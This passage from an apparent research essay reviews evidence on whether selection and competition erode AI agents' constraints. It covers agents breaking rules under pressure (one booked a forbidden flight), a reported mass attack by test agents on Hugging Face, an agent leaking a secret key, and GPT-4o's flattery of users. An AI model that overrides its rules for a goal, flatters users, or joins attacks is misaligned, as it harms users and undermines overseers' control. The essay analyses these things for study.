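Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. The evidence from it consists of individual threads, so it can't show how often agents misbehaved or whether their behavior got worse. In one thread, agents joined an invented religion about lobsters. One of the threads the paper classes as collusion began when an agent published a secret access key. Other agents joked along, but they also warned readers not to use the key and advised replacing it.

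### Pressure without selection

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied rule-breaking without copying or selecting anything. They gave agents tasks that conflicted with a rule. In one, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. When it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it decided to book a flight as an exception. It should have explained that it couldn't do the task within the rules.

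The main measure was the share of rule checks that an agent passed. For GPT-4o, this fell from 71.1 per cent under low pressure to 54.5 per cent under high pressure, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 69.2 to 46.8 per cent. GPT-4o achieved its goals more often under high pressure (69.0 per cent, up from 60.9), but Gemini achieved them less often (58.5 per cent, down from 66.3). This difference matters for selection because owners who care about results will copy rule-breakers only if breaking rules helps agents achieve their goals.

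Jiang and Tang also tried hiding signs of urgency and failure from the part of the agent that makes plans. With those signs hidden, Gemini's decline in rule-keeping was more than 40% smaller, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* warns that a model can rank highly on standard tests and still produce strategies that undermine cooperation in a large group. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also treats groups as a separate source of danger, because harmful behaviour can emerge from interactions or spread from one compromised agent. Its case studies measure whether planted attacks persist in two software frameworks for agents, so they don't test these group effects.

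In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The rest didn't prevent the attack, which is discouraging for any plan that relies on agents to restrain each other. However, the incident isn't evidence that selection had favoured the attackers.

The laboratory studies differ most in whether anything was selected at all.

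| Study | What varied | What was copied | Who or what selected | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Survivors' strategies, as advice | Scores in the game | 10 generations | Generosity rose with one model and fell with another |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Selfish and cooperative strategies | Successful users' agents | Simulated users | At least 100 generations | Selfishness dominated in large groups |
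| El and Zou | Messages | Winning messages, through training | Simulated audiences | One round | Honesty mostly fell with one audience; mixed with another |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow test | Workflows | The best-scoring workflow | Programming exercises | 20 rounds | Refusals fell |
| Shao and colleagues, coding notes | One agent's notes | Its own strategies | Nobody chose between agents | 3 rounds | Refusals fell |
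| Wang and colleagues | The agents' own outputs | Patterns in those outputs, through training | Nobody outside the system | 20 rounds | Safety and truthfulness fell |
| Jiang and Tang | The pressure on each agent | Nothing | Nobody | Single tasks | Rule-keeping fell |

### Model families on Hugging Face

The best record of descent among AI models outside the laboratory comes from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on the platform and traced which models people had derived from others. Models in the same family tend to resemble each other, and families vary widely in size. These models therefore show variation, heredity and differences in how many descendants they have.

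Most of the lineages people use are short. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been modified two or more times. In the two-type model without enforcement, compliance falls from 99 per cent to 98.96 per cent in two generations. If constraints have eroded noticeably among the AI models people use, the cause can't be small advantages building up over many generations.

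Laufer and his co-authors did find one change that looks like erosion. Licences tend to drift from restrictive, commercial terms in the original model towards permissive or copyleft terms in its descendants. A permissive licence lets people do almost anything with a model, while a copyleft licence lets them modify it but requires them to share the result on the same terms. The researchers had good reason to be surprised by the drift, since some restrictive licences require anyone who publishes a modified model to keep the original restrictions.

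The drift in licences is a real case of people dropping constraints as they copy AI models, but it supports the evolutionary argument only weakly. A licence restricts a model's users and doesn't change how the model behaves, and a move to copyleft replaces one obligation with another. The drift is also a difference between models and their descendants, so it counts as change within a lineage. Evidence of selection would have to show that models with looser licences leave more descendants because of those licences.

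The documentation for later models is also shorter and relies more on templates and automatically generated text. Good documentation takes time to write and mostly helps strangers, so this may be a better example of a burdensome constraint weakening. But people may simply have less to say about a small modification than about a new model.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and three days later it began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

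Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

This was close to Darwin's unconscious selection, because users' ratings helped determine which answers became more common. It was a real-world counterpart to El and Zou's experiment, except that users could talk to the model for days and notice what was wrong. Because OpenAI alone controlled the model, the flattery reached users almost at once and OpenAI could remove it almost as fast.

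A critic of the evolutionary argument can fairly cite the withdrawal as a case of a developer restoring what selection had removed. But the withdrawal, like the pauses in 2026, also served the company, because the update had become an embarrassment. Flattery harmed the users themselves, and they would have had less reason to complain about a model that misled strangers on their behalf.

### From written rules to deep learning

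Hendrycks uses the move from symbolic systems, whose rules people could read, to deep learning as his historical example of competition eroding safety. The loss of transparency could weaken enforcement by making disobedience harder to detect. His claim holds only if competition displaced the older systems and those systems were safer because people could read their rules.

The first part is doubtful, because large symbolic systems were often hard to understand in practice. In the 1980s, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to configure customers' orders. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and keeping them up to date took a great deal of work. Such systems also did little harm largely because their abilities were so limited.

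There is better evidence that competition drove the change. In 2012 a deep-learning system won an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years almost every entrant used deep learning. The contest ranked entries by accuracy, so a system gained nothing by being easier to understand. However, the losing systems also learned from examples, using visual features that people had designed, so they weren't symbolic either.

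Competition thus removed a property that nobody was rewarding, and losing it brought a very large gain in performance. This somewhat supports Hendrycks's argument, but it is much weaker evidence about constraints that put an agent at a small disadvantage and that customers or courts want it to keep.

Later competition also rewarded models that were easier to control. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions over answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This fits Rinehart's claim that competition improves alignment, at least where the buyer benefits. But the instruction-following models were no easier to inspect than GPT-3, so buyers gained some control over what a model did without regaining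 the transparency that Hendrycks thinks competition removed.
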